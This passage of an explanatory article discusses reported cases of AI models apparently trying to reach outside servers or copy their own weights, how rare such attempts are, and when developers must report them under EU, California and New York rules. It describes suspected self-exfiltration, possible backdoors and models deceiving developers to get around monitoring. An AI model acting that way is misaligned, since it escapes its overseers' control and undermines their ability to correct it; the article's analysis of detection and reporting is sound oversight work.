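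Cohere then published its raw records. One sceptic who examined them was convinced that the model invents suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor or deliberate concealment, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*. The training explanation therefore looks more likely. Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's, which is a reason to check its interpretation but not to dismiss the records.

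CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service that handles 10 million agent actions in that time. An investigator who reruns the task a few dozen times and sees no attempt has therefore learned little about whether the model made the copy.

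### When a suspicion has to be reported

A full investigation of an agent's behaviour could take weeks or months, as METR acknowledges, but some legal deadlines are only days long.

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its rules for the most capable models list "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach. This wording covers both theft and self-exfiltration, so a developer doesn't have to determine which occurred before reporting. It also doesn't need proof that its model caused the breach if it suspects this with reasonable likelihood.

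California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is narrower, covering unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, only if death or bodily injury results. A developer may also have to report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A self-exfiltration that hurt nobody might therefore fall outside the law.

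New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter deadline. The version legislators passed in 2025 expressly covered the theft or "escape" of weights. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so a developer should check whether the final definition covers a harmless leak.

| Rules | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
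| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, as passed in 2025 | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it |

Suppose a developer discovered a reportable leak of weights on July 20, the day OpenAI recognised its agents. Its first report would be due on July 23 in New York, July 25 under the EU code and August 4 in California. OpenAI shut down its overlooked checkpoint on July 29, so a developer in a similar position might have to file two of the three reports before it had found all its copies. A regulator might also argue that the deadlines ran from an earlier alert. The team should record when it learned each fact, who learned it and what they thought it meant at the time.
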